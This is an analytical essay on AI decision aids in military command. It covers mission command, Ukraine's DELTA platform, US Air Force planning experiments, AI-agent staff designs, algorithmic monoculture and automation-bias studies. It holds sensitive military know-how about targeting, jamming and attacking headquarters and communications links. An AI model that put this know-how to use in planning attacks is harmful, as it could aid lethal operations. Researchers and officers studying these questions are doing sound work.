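Decisions also move up the hierarchy more easily than they move back down. A general can take over a decision in seconds, but subordinates who have spent weeks following detailed instructions may hesitate when they have to decide for themselves. Major Salvatore Corrado describes how this happens in a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*. When a tactical commander departs slightly from what superiors expect, the superiors see it on their data feeds and feel compelled to step in. Repeated intervention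 erodes trust and makes subordinates less used to deciding alone.

### What tips the balance

The location of data and computers matters because small units have little electrical power to spare. The Republic of Agora (2023) explains that most cannot support links that carry a lot of data with little delay, but they can have a fast link for small amounts of data, which is enough to track what is happening around them. A headquarters can tolerate more delay but needs as complete a picture as possible. These limits favour putting large databases and powerful models at headquarters and smaller programs at the front.

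However, a headquarters full of analysts and computers is an attractive target for long-range missiles. Dispersing it requires software to take over many of its tasks. The data for that software must be accessible from many places over whatever network is working, which gives hackers more ways in. A dispersed headquarters can still be highly centralised, with officers in a dozen vehicles in different woods sending every decision to the same general.

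Communications affect who can intervene. Johnson points out that China and Russia are well equipped to jam radios and to locate headquarters from their signals. Even a much weaker enemy can exploit poor communications security. In 2009, Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software to intercept unsecured video from American Predator drones. When a link fails, the tactical general loses control and the unit has to decide for itself. The unit can keep using a small model that runs on its own equipment, but if it relies on a distant server, it loses the AI's analysis along with its orders.

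Permissions determine how much senior commanders can do while the link still works. Fazekas wants to make it impossible for higher headquarters to bypass the chain of command. A complete ban would go too far, since it might have kept Bateman's platoon from being warned. A better rule could let senior officers pass information down without also making the decision. The battalion commander could tell the platoon leader about the tanks, and the platoon leader or the company commander would decide how to respond.

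Captain Elizabeth McLamb, in a 2020 paper that Air University also summarises, argues that senior commanders must explicitly delegate authority and resist the central control that advanced networks make possible. Captain Esther Yoon, in a 2021 paper from the same collection, opposes linking every aircraft, ship and sensor to a central operations centre because, she argues, this spreads responsibility across a large staff and makes individuals afraid to take risks. Even a highly centralised decision can leave no one clearly accountable if twenty officers in the same room each handled part of it.

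Officers' habits also influence how they use what the software allows. *From Tools to Teammates*, an Australian Army paper that draws on interviews with serving officers, stresses that plans for autonomous systems depend on the choices soldiers make about using them. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the French Army has observed that "centralising digital tools", together with bureaucracy, can paralyse or discourage initiative. *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian staff-college paper, likewise argues that digital command systems undermine mission command.

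### NATO, Russian and Chinese command cultures

Armed forces differ both in who commands a unit and in how much that person leaves to subordinates.

| Armed force | Who commands a unit | What subordinates may decide |
|---|---|---|
| NATO forces | One commander | In doctrine, how to reach the result; in practice, this varies by country and operation |
| Russia | One commander, with a political officer as a deputy | Mostly how to carry out a prescribed plan |
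| China | A commander and a political commissar of equal standing, under a Communist Party committee | Routine matters; the committee settles major ones, though a commander can act first in an emergency |

Russia's principle of one-man command (*edinonachalie*) gives the commander full authority over a unit and personal responsibility for it. This closely resembles NATO's unity of command, but Russian commanders traditionally prescribe more of how a task is done than NATO commanders do. A force can therefore have a clear line of accountability while delegating very little. AI would fit easily into such a system, because a general who already writes detailed orders could use it to write them faster and to check whether units obey.

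*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reports that Ukrainian and foreign observers credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority over Russia, especially in the early months of the invasion. That is some evidence for delegation, but the two armies also differed in morale, preparation and knowledge of the ground, so nobody can attribute Ukraine's advantage to command style alone.

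In China's military, the commander leads operations and the commissar leads political work, which keeps the armed forces under the party's control. A shared digital picture might help the two agree more quickly. It might also let higher party committees follow a unit's decisions closely, giving its leaders a reason to wait for approval. Both of these effects are guesses. Johnson cites researchers in the Chinese military's official newspaper who expect AI to automate command decisions for autonomous weapons, but automation could serve a central headquarters as easily as a local one.

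*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also reports that some Chinese military thinkers now favour more flexibility and local initiative. It cites a paper by Larry Wortzel, listed as *Chinese Army's Rigidity Inhibits Mission Command*, a title that suggests rigidity is still an obstacle.

According to the same article, Western forces may be particularly well placed to use AI to empower subordinates because they have a tradition of delegation. That tradition probably helps, since officers who know the principle can at least object when a superior ignores it. But it did not stop targeting decisions from moving up the hierarchy in Afghanistan. The clearest observed examples in this debate of technology accompanying a shift of control upward come from the United States, even though its doctrine favours mission command.

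### Shared targets in Ukraine

Ukraine has used networked command software across an active front, so its experience is more informative than an exercise. Matei and Reed describe how Ukraine's DELTA system grew from a digital map into a cloud-based platform for the entire military. One application, Avengers, searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. Another, Vezha, processes drone footage to help analysts identify and classify objects. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries.

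A platform of this kind lets units share information directly with each other. When a drone team marks an enemy gun on a shared map, a neighbouring unit can see it without waiting for a report to go up one chain of command and down another. This saves time and means the neighbouring unit may know about the gun before its own brigade commander does.

Matei and Reed present DELTA as evidence that such systems can bring decisive advantages, but the NATO exercise tested only whether the systems could work together. They also report no change in who may approve a strike. In the fictional scene that opens their article, an intelligence captain near Bakhmut receives an alert about an armoured column. He has the information he needs but still has to request a strike, which he does through DELTA.

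On this evidence, information in Ukraine has moved sideways between units, but formal authority has not clearly moved with it. Daily practice could still change under the old rules. Suppose a brigade commander has given an artillery battery standing permission to fire at any confirmed enemy gun within range. Targets marked by a neighbouring unit's drones give the battery commander more chances to use that permission, perhaps many times a day. The brigade commander delegated the authority before those targets were marked, and she is accountable for every shot, including those at targets she never saw.

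## Can machine support reduce dependence on a single commander?

A force with one commander for each unit depends on that person's attention, because any decision reserved for the commander has to wait until they have considered it. For example, a brigade commander can authorise her artillery in advance so that the battery can fire while she sleeps. Otherwise, every shot would have to wait for her. The force also depends on the commander being alive and in contact, and on their judgement, since the whole unit acts on their mistakes.

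Armed forces dealt with these problems long before AI. A staff handles work that would take up the commander's attention, a line of succession settles who takes over if she dies, and experienced subordinates can tell her when she is wrong. An AI decision aid might add to each of these remedies by filtering reports and drafting plans, conveying her intent to units that have lost contact, or giving her a second opinion. Most of the published test results are about drafting plans.

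### Saving the commander's attention

In 2025, the US Air Force ran the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas. In the summer experiment, DASH 2, seven teams of developers watched crews choose weapons for targets without AI, then built software to help them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

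That is about 300 solutions per problem. No commander can read 300 plans for striking one target, so software or a staff officer has to discard nearly all of them before she sees any. The tools save time thinking of options but add to the work of choosing between them.

Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, gave a more cautious account than the official announcement. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Ten is far short of 30 times three, so the two accounts may describe different tools or tasks. He also said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering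 that clouds would block the sensor.

DASH 3, later that year, produced much better results. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, Canadian and British operators tested tools that planned more complicated operations, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

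These initial results come from a simulation and compare the best software with typical human performance. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure may therefore not cover the kind of mistake that General Claude described. One of the operators, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, thought some of the machine's plans were about 80% of a solution and a good place to start.

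Even if the figures hold up in the field, faster drafting does not make a force less dependent on its commander's attention. Suppose a commander needs ten minutes to study the options and decide. If the draft takes 19 minutes, the whole process takes 29, and her part is about a third of it. If the draft takes one minute, the process takes 11, and her part is more than 90% of it. Her superiors will then have good reason to ask why she needs the full ten minutes.

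The Air Force has continued the experiments with MASH, a larger two-week event. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the organisers said varied AI tools could work together to speed up strikes. According to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between operators and software, though analysts were still working through the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes what appears to be the same event, where researchers collected data on operators' workload. Workload is a better guide to the commander's attention than the number of plans. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources.

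### A commander who is dead or out of contact

When the company commander at the river lost her radio link, she still remembered her superior's intent. An AI decision aid on her own equipment might have helped her further by comparing her move to the ford with a stored copy of the brigade's plan and warning her that the mortars were aimed elsewhere. But it would have had no information about changes elsewhere after the link failed.

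A more ambitious aid could imitate the missing commander. A scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an aid called "Niner+" for the commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of around 600 to 1,200 soldiers. Niner+ has trained beside its commander for years and has learned her tactics, habits and weaknesses. If she dies in battle, the next officer in line takes over, as he would today, and must decide whether to keep using Niner+. Switching it off would mean losing years of learning. But if he keeps it and follows its advice by instinct, the software in effect commands the battlegroup, although he formally holds command and must answer for the result.

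This is a thought experiment, and the article's practical objections are at least as strong as the one about succession. An armoured vehicle has little room or power for servers, and connecting to distant servers emits a signal that the enemy can detect. A commander who relies on the software may also stay in the headquarters instead of going forward to see the battle.

An imitation could also undo some of the freedom that mission command gives to subordinates. The company commander knows from her superior's intent why she is at the river, and she judges for herself what to do there. A simulated battalion commander could answer her question by telling her to stay at the bridge. If she obeyed, she would be following a detailed order that no person had given, and her real superior could later truthfully say that he never told her to stay.

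The Air Force experiments don't help much here, because they measured the speed, number and quality of plans that connected crews produced, not how a unit copes after it loses its commander.

Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, describes the nearest reported equivalent to a machine replacement for a commander. Engineers led by Jia Chenxing built the software at a college of China's National Defence University, and it has supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of China's People's Liberation Army. They modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personalities and flaws. They confine it to a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. Commanding simulated troops avoids the hardest part of replacing a dead commander, which is getting tired people to follow a new one in the middle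 of a battle.

More recent Chinese work aims to assist commanders. CW Pakistan (2026) reports that a team led by Bo Huang published a paper in March about an AI agent for battalion headquarters, which the team says is already part of a command platform. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* appears to relay a South China Morning Post report on the same work. In simulated amphibious assaults, the system reportedly made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. Its accuracy of more than 90% was in identifying relevant information, not in choosing the right action.

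Readers have good reason to be careful with these reports. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) argues that the South China Morning Post completely misrepresented an earlier paper, apparently from the same Chinese journal. According to Pekingnology, that paper contained no military AI and no experiment on the commercial chatbots the newspaper named. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes an AI "command brain" as a distant goal for Chinese military researchers, and finds too little reliable information to measure how far the PLA has adopted AI.

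### A second opinion on the commander's judgement

China may also want AI because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two officers at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, and he has never commanded troops in the field. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. In a related article, the same researchers suggested that China's leaders might use AI decision aids to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

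China's official military newspaper rejects the idea that machine support can reduce dependence on a single commander. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles for statements that the human commander keeps final authority over AI, and found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. These are keyword counts from a newspaper that prints only what the military authorises, so they show the official position but not what officers think or what Xi will do. The newspaper argues that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, which would still be true if the software made better decisions than the officers.

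Most proposals elsewhere would keep the commander and add a machine to critique the commander's plans. In The Cove's example, an AI aid called Niner+ checks the commander's draft intent against her superior's orders, models the enemy's actions to find weaknesses in her plan, and warns her when she is too tired to think clearly. It also simulates each course of action tens of thousands of times.

Software that replaces a commander should decide as she would have, but software that critiques her decisions is useful because it catches what she misses. Software that copies her flaws, as the Chinese engineers intended, would tend to approve her mistaken decisions. Niner+ is supposed to do both jobs, so its designers would have to make sure that it learned her weaknesses without adopting them.

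Adding a machine can also leave the commander with fewer opinions to draw on. In the scenario imagined in The Cove's article, Niner+'s assessment differs from that of the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain. The commander has worked with the software for years but has known the captain for only weeks, so she is likely to trust the software more. If she often sides with it, the captain may stop arguing, and the commander would then lose the adviser most likely to notice what Niner+ missed.

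DASH 3 provides some evidence that machine critics could help with problems that software can calculate. If the best tools make valid plans twice as often as people do, they could probably catch a plan that requires more fuel than is available. However, the experiment compared software's plans with people's. A second opinion is valuable when it leads a commander to drop a bad plan, and the published figures don't measure how often software's objections did that.

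### Three designs for a staff with AI agents

Benjamin Jensen and Kwon argued that AI can strengthen mission command, and Jensen has also proposed replacing much of the staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations: Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* that today's headquarters are too slow and too easy to disrupt. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the study in July 2025. Most staffs still use a structure about 200 years old, with separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions. The study describes three smaller staffs built around AI agents, each based on the work of a different sociologist.

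In the networked staff, the sections remain but are smaller, and each has an agent. The intelligence agent predicts what the enemy might do and passes its predictions to the artillery agent, which looks for targets and checks the available ammunition. Officers in each section review the agents' output.

In the relational staff, several clusters of agents each write a complete plan within seconds. A "switcher", probably the commander, compares them. She might ask one cluster for a defence that channels the enemy into artillery fire, and another for an attack that disrupts the enemy before it can advance.

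In the adaptive staff, a small group of officers works through a planning agent. The plan is never final, because operations agents keep adjusting it as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. The officers and the commander steer these revisions.

| Staff | What people mainly do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | Check each section's output | Links between the agents can fail |
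| Relational | Compare complete plans | Too much depends on one switcher or a few |
| Adaptive | Steer continuous revisions | Constant changes can confuse or delay action |

The relational staff would make a force more dependent on its commander. It has the fewest people, and if the switcher lacks the experience to ask good questions, nobody else is there to ask them. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China might try to jam, blackmail or assassinate switchers because there would be so few of them. The networked staff depends less on any one person, but it may have nobody with the authority to settle disagreements between its sections.

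Jensen and Strohmeyer tested the designs mainly by asking chatbots about them. They loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI. They then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models explained each sociologist's ideas, used them to redesign the staff, listed each design's strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how it would handle three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a large missile and air strike, and a landing. In three workshops, groups averaging ten experienced officers discussed the results. The models also gave each design 90 scores.

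| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Reported average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The study favors the adaptive staff because its feedback loops let it change plans quickly, and because it gives China no single set of important people or computers to attack. The adaptive staff also doesn't have to wait for a switcher to choose between plans. According to the study's summary, the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario, but the appendix puts the relational staff ahead in the landing. The adaptive staff's three scores average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, though it would still come first.

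A larger problem is that the scores are opinions from chatbots, and the same chatbots helped devise the designs. The differences are statistically significant, but this only means that the models answered fairly consistently when asked the same question 30 times. These repetitions don't test how a staff would perform. The scores also compare the three new designs with each other and not with an existing headquarters, so they can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produce better options faster than today's larger ones.

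Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and want several years of wargames to test the designs properly. In a short summary for Defense One (2025), Jensen wrote that any staff with AI agents should be able to handle all three campaigns. Testing that claim requires people to work in such a staff while communications are failing.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the study, which calls for more spending on computing and recommends that the office build on a series of experiments Matthew Strohmeyer directed there. Strohmeyer now works for Scale AI. These interests don't make the designs bad, but they are a reason to wait for independent tests.

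Jensen and Strohmeyer also make a good argument against their own preference. Early in a blockade, a small decision can start a war. They recall the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that a relational staff might be safer then because a person has to choose between the plans, in which case a force would benefit from depending on someone's judgement.

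### When every officer uses the same aid

Suppose a brigade commander asks three officers whether a column of vehicles is hostile and goes with the majority. Each officer is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two officers are wrong. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

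Now all three officers follow the same AI decision aid, which is wrong 5% of the time. Each officer makes half as many mistakes as before, but they all make the same ones, so the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. Over 1,000 such decisions, the commander can expect 50 wrong answers instead of 28.

| Arrangement | One officer is wrong | The majority is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
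| Three independent officers | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three officers following one aid | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three officers following independent aids | 5% | 0.7% | Almost never (about 0.01%) |

Commanders seldom decide by vote, so the last column may matter more. If three battalions each face a similar decision, the shared aid halves the average number of mistakes but raises the chance that all three make one from one in 1,000 to one in 20. A brigade can usually recover when one battalion makes a mistake, because it can send help from the other two.

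Computer scientists call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one variety of a crop and can lose everything to one disease. Monoculture also helps an enemy, because a trick that fools a shared aid will work on every unit that uses it, while deceiving three officers who think differently may take a different trick for each.

The example generously assumes that the officers' own mistakes are independent. They probably went to the same schools, learned the same doctrine and looked at the same outdated map. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time and the shared aid would halve that. So whether an aid makes the group better or worse depends on how similar the officers' errors were before they had it.

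It also depends on whether the officers check the aid. Suppose they accept all its correct answers and independently reject some of its wrong ones. Each officer would have to catch about 46% of the aid's mistakes to bring the majority's error rate back down to 2.8%. For a commander who decides alone, an aid that lowers her error rate from 10% to 5% is simply an improvement, provided that other units can still notice when she is wrong.

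Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise part of the danger, warning that the way a company trains a model could influence a staff's decisions as much as a well-made briefing slide. Their relational staff is particularly exposed because its clusters of agents, which are supposed to compete and attack each other's plans, may share the same blind spots if they all run on one model. A commander can make the agents' answers more varied by raising a setting that controls randomness, but that won't add anything the model never learned.

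The CSIS scoring has a similar weakness. Three models from three companies rated the adaptive staff best overall, but all three were given the same 200 texts and the same prompts, and they were probably trained on much of the same material. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three officers who had worked in three different headquarters.

### Dependence on networks, data and suppliers

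One advantage of a shared aid is that its owner can correct it everywhere at once, faster than any training course could improve every officer. In DASH 2, a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. But an equally small mistake in an update would spread just as quickly.

The aid also needs a network. All three CSIS designs assume enough computing power and communications to keep the agents supplied with data, and Chinese doctrine calls for attacking those communications links. Jensen and Strohmeyer therefore want officers who can take control when the network fails. The commander's own judgement would matter most at that point, but she may be out of practice at using it, as Johnson fears junior officers will be.

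Units that use different models can still fail in the same way if the models rely on the same false reports. Lim argues that the purges in China give officers a strong reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, because they have seen their superiors disappear. Planning software that uses readiness and supply reports would build those exaggerations into its plans. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar are much less exposed, so the problem is worst in the planning tools that might compensate for inexperienced commanders.

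Lim found no article in the military newspaper that connected false reporting to the quality of AI training data, although the newspaper discusses both. He can't tell whether Chinese officers have missed the problem or just can't write about it.

Armed forces can do more about their dependence on suppliers. For the DASH experiments, the Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools side by side. Kevin McFarland, a project manager at the laboratory, said this moves the department away from being locked into one company's system. If a supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt or falls out with the Pentagon as Anthropic did, the Air Force could replace that supplier's tool and keep the rest.

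Two companies can sell competing targeting software with different names and screens, both built on the same large language model from a third company. An officer who checks one against the other would get the same wrong answer twice, and could reasonably take it for confirmation. To prevent that, a buyer would have to ask each company which model its product uses, what data it reads and who can update it.

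## Do officers still exercise judgement when a machine recommends?

An officer who uses an AI decision aid still has to decide whether to believe each recommendation. When she approves a strike that the aid proposed, her approval is supposed to make her answerable for it. But her approval shows accountability only if she could tell a good recommendation from a bad one and was free to reject a bad one.

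Counting her refusals doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong.

| What the officer does | Wrong recommendations approved | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 9 (on average) | 9 (on average) |
| Rejects 10 after checking, 8 of them wrong | 2 | 2 |

If 10 of a machine's 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who checks them all and catches every mistake will reject 10. An officer who rejects 10 at random has the same rejection rate, but on average she stops only one mistake and rejects nine good recommendations. A test of judgement therefore has to record whether the advice was right, not just how often officers reject it.

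### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an officer follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software raised no alert. In both cases she relies on the software's output instead of the search she would otherwise have made. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls this "accept-and-forget" thinking, in which a leader who receives information quickly assumes that the machine has already checked it.

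Anchoring is a separate problem, in which the first plan or number people see pulls their later judgements towards it, even after they learn that it is poor. Human plans can have the same effect, but an aid can draft a plan in seconds, so officers in a headquarters that uses an aid will usually see the machine's plan first.

Time pressure makes both problems worse because it leaves less time to check. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in which an AI system tells a lieutenant colonel to fire on a drone swarm over the Baltics. She tries to reach a unit that could look at the sky, but the enemy is jamming the radios. A timer on her screen gives her 60 seconds. She suspects a trap but has no way to check whether she is right.

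In the same scene, a newly arrived officer reminds her that the system was almost always right in training. A good record is a sensible reason to trust an aid, but it also makes people worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This happens because mistakes are rare, so finding one takes a long time. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, an officer will spend almost 17 hours checking for every mistake she finds. It would be understandable if she stopped, but her commander may still be relying on her to catch mistakes.

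Rank adds another kind of pressure. If a colonel has told his staff to trust the aid and keep the strikes moving, a captain who questions a recommendation is also questioning the colonel. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way institutions evaluate their officers determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or as a source of delay. When standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin attribute the mistake to the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not to automation bias in the soldiers who obey them.

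The number of recommendations also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision aids affect people's responses to a recommendation from how they affect the number of lawful targets a force can generate and attack. The two effects can combine. An officer who properly examines ten targets an hour has six minutes for each, but she would have only one minute for each if the aid produced 60 an hour.

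### "The machine said it was okay"

Something like this happened in a US Army War College planning exercise on 18 July 2025. Officers on a course for theatre army staffs were playing a game set in the Pacific. One team had access to Donovan, Scale AI's platform, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions.

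Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, but one deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team put off the necessary changes and nearly lost.

They treat this as a case of both anchoring and automation bias, which is plausible. But the players found the flaw themselves, so they were still exercising some judgement. Teams also cling to bad plans that people wrote, particularly after working on them for half an hour. To separate the machine's influence from ordinary stubbornness, the organisers would have needed another team that received the same flawed plan from a human planner.

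The other exercise, on 1 July, is harder to interpret. Army strategists on their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about something its data and instructions don't already suggest. But the scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the students missed it too. The facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out ever since it stopped being a popular news topic, which points to a cause other than the software.

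The students also ended up with a policy far less aggressive than the one the machine first recommended, so on that question, at least, they didn't simply follow its recommendation.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the War College is running more exercises to follow it up. Newer models have far surpassed GPT-4o and would probably be better at detecting a shortage of ships or fuel, which would have prevented this mistake. The next team would also have a stronger reason to believe the machine was right.

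### Experiments with aircraft and targets

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the machine from the effect of bad advice in general. The largest of the earlier ones, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They gave an answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. In control rounds, they received no suggestion.

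People's over-reliance on the algorithm varied with their background in AI, but it did not rise or fall steadily with knowledge. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Armed forces that give officers only a short course in AI may therefore make them more likely to over-rely on it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant learned to recognise enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The first five were easier, and participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. The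 experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into a mistake. This may be partly because they were better at the task. With only two possible answers, people who scored 52% in practice did barely better than guessing and had little reason to prefer their own answer. But the gap remains in the adjusted estimate, which takes practice scores into account.

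The last row of the table probably overstates how often people reject good advice. It appears to show that they do this much more often than they accept bad advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when an algorithm is more reliable. But the cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The study counts 516, nearly all of those rounds, so it must include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

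The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see the greater trust in advisers described as well tested as well calibrated, and it's the right instinct for an officer to have. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The cadets were trusting the description, so outside the laboratory somebody has to make sure that it is true.

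The participants were volunteer cadets in their early twenties rather than officers with years of command experience, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training for some of the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. Its researchers built a detailed replica of a decision aid used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was strongest where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

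The two experiments are the best evidence so far that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. A reader's summary on Schneier on Security describes both as comparing AI recommendations with those of human analysts. If so, they show that soldiers respond to the source of a recommendation, but not that they can judge which recommendations are wrong. An officer who distrusts every AI recommendation involving civilians will prevent some terrible strikes, but she may also turn to a human analyst whose recommendation is worse.

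Explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion, and the researchers report that they also made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. The second effect matters more, because if an explanation only makes people agree more often, they will also accept more bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that designs work best when they get users to verify the output independently.

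Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, give a much higher figure for automation bias than the cadets' 8.3%. They write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. They take the figure from another work and don't say what task it describes. Different tasks could produce very different rates, but nobody should apply the higher figure to military officers without knowing where it came from.

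Wartime practice is even harder to judge. Another reader on Schneier on Security quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that refers to reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli decision aid, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that operators' use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels their commanders had accepted. If they are right, the decisive judgement came from whoever chose those levels.

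In all these experiments, participants saw the recommendation. War on the Rocks points out that a commander with automation bias still sees the alternatives but discounts them. If software has already removed an option, even a perfectly sceptical commander can't consider it, because they never see it.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show how much an organisation's habits can matter. The US Army operates Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and the US Navy has Aegis on its ships. Both can detect, classify and fire at approaching aircraft largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

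*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the two systems as a case study in how an organisation's policies affect automation bias. CSET concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that choices in any of these areas can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible.

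Unlike the survey experiments, this comparison deals with crews who had real missiles. However, the two services have different missions, and a ship's crew in the Gulf doesn't face the same threats as a battery guarding an army. That may explain some of the difference in how they use automation.

The worst example of the opposite mistake also involved Aegis. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's account, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The crew did exercise judgement, in that people and not the machine decided, but following the machine would have saved the passengers.

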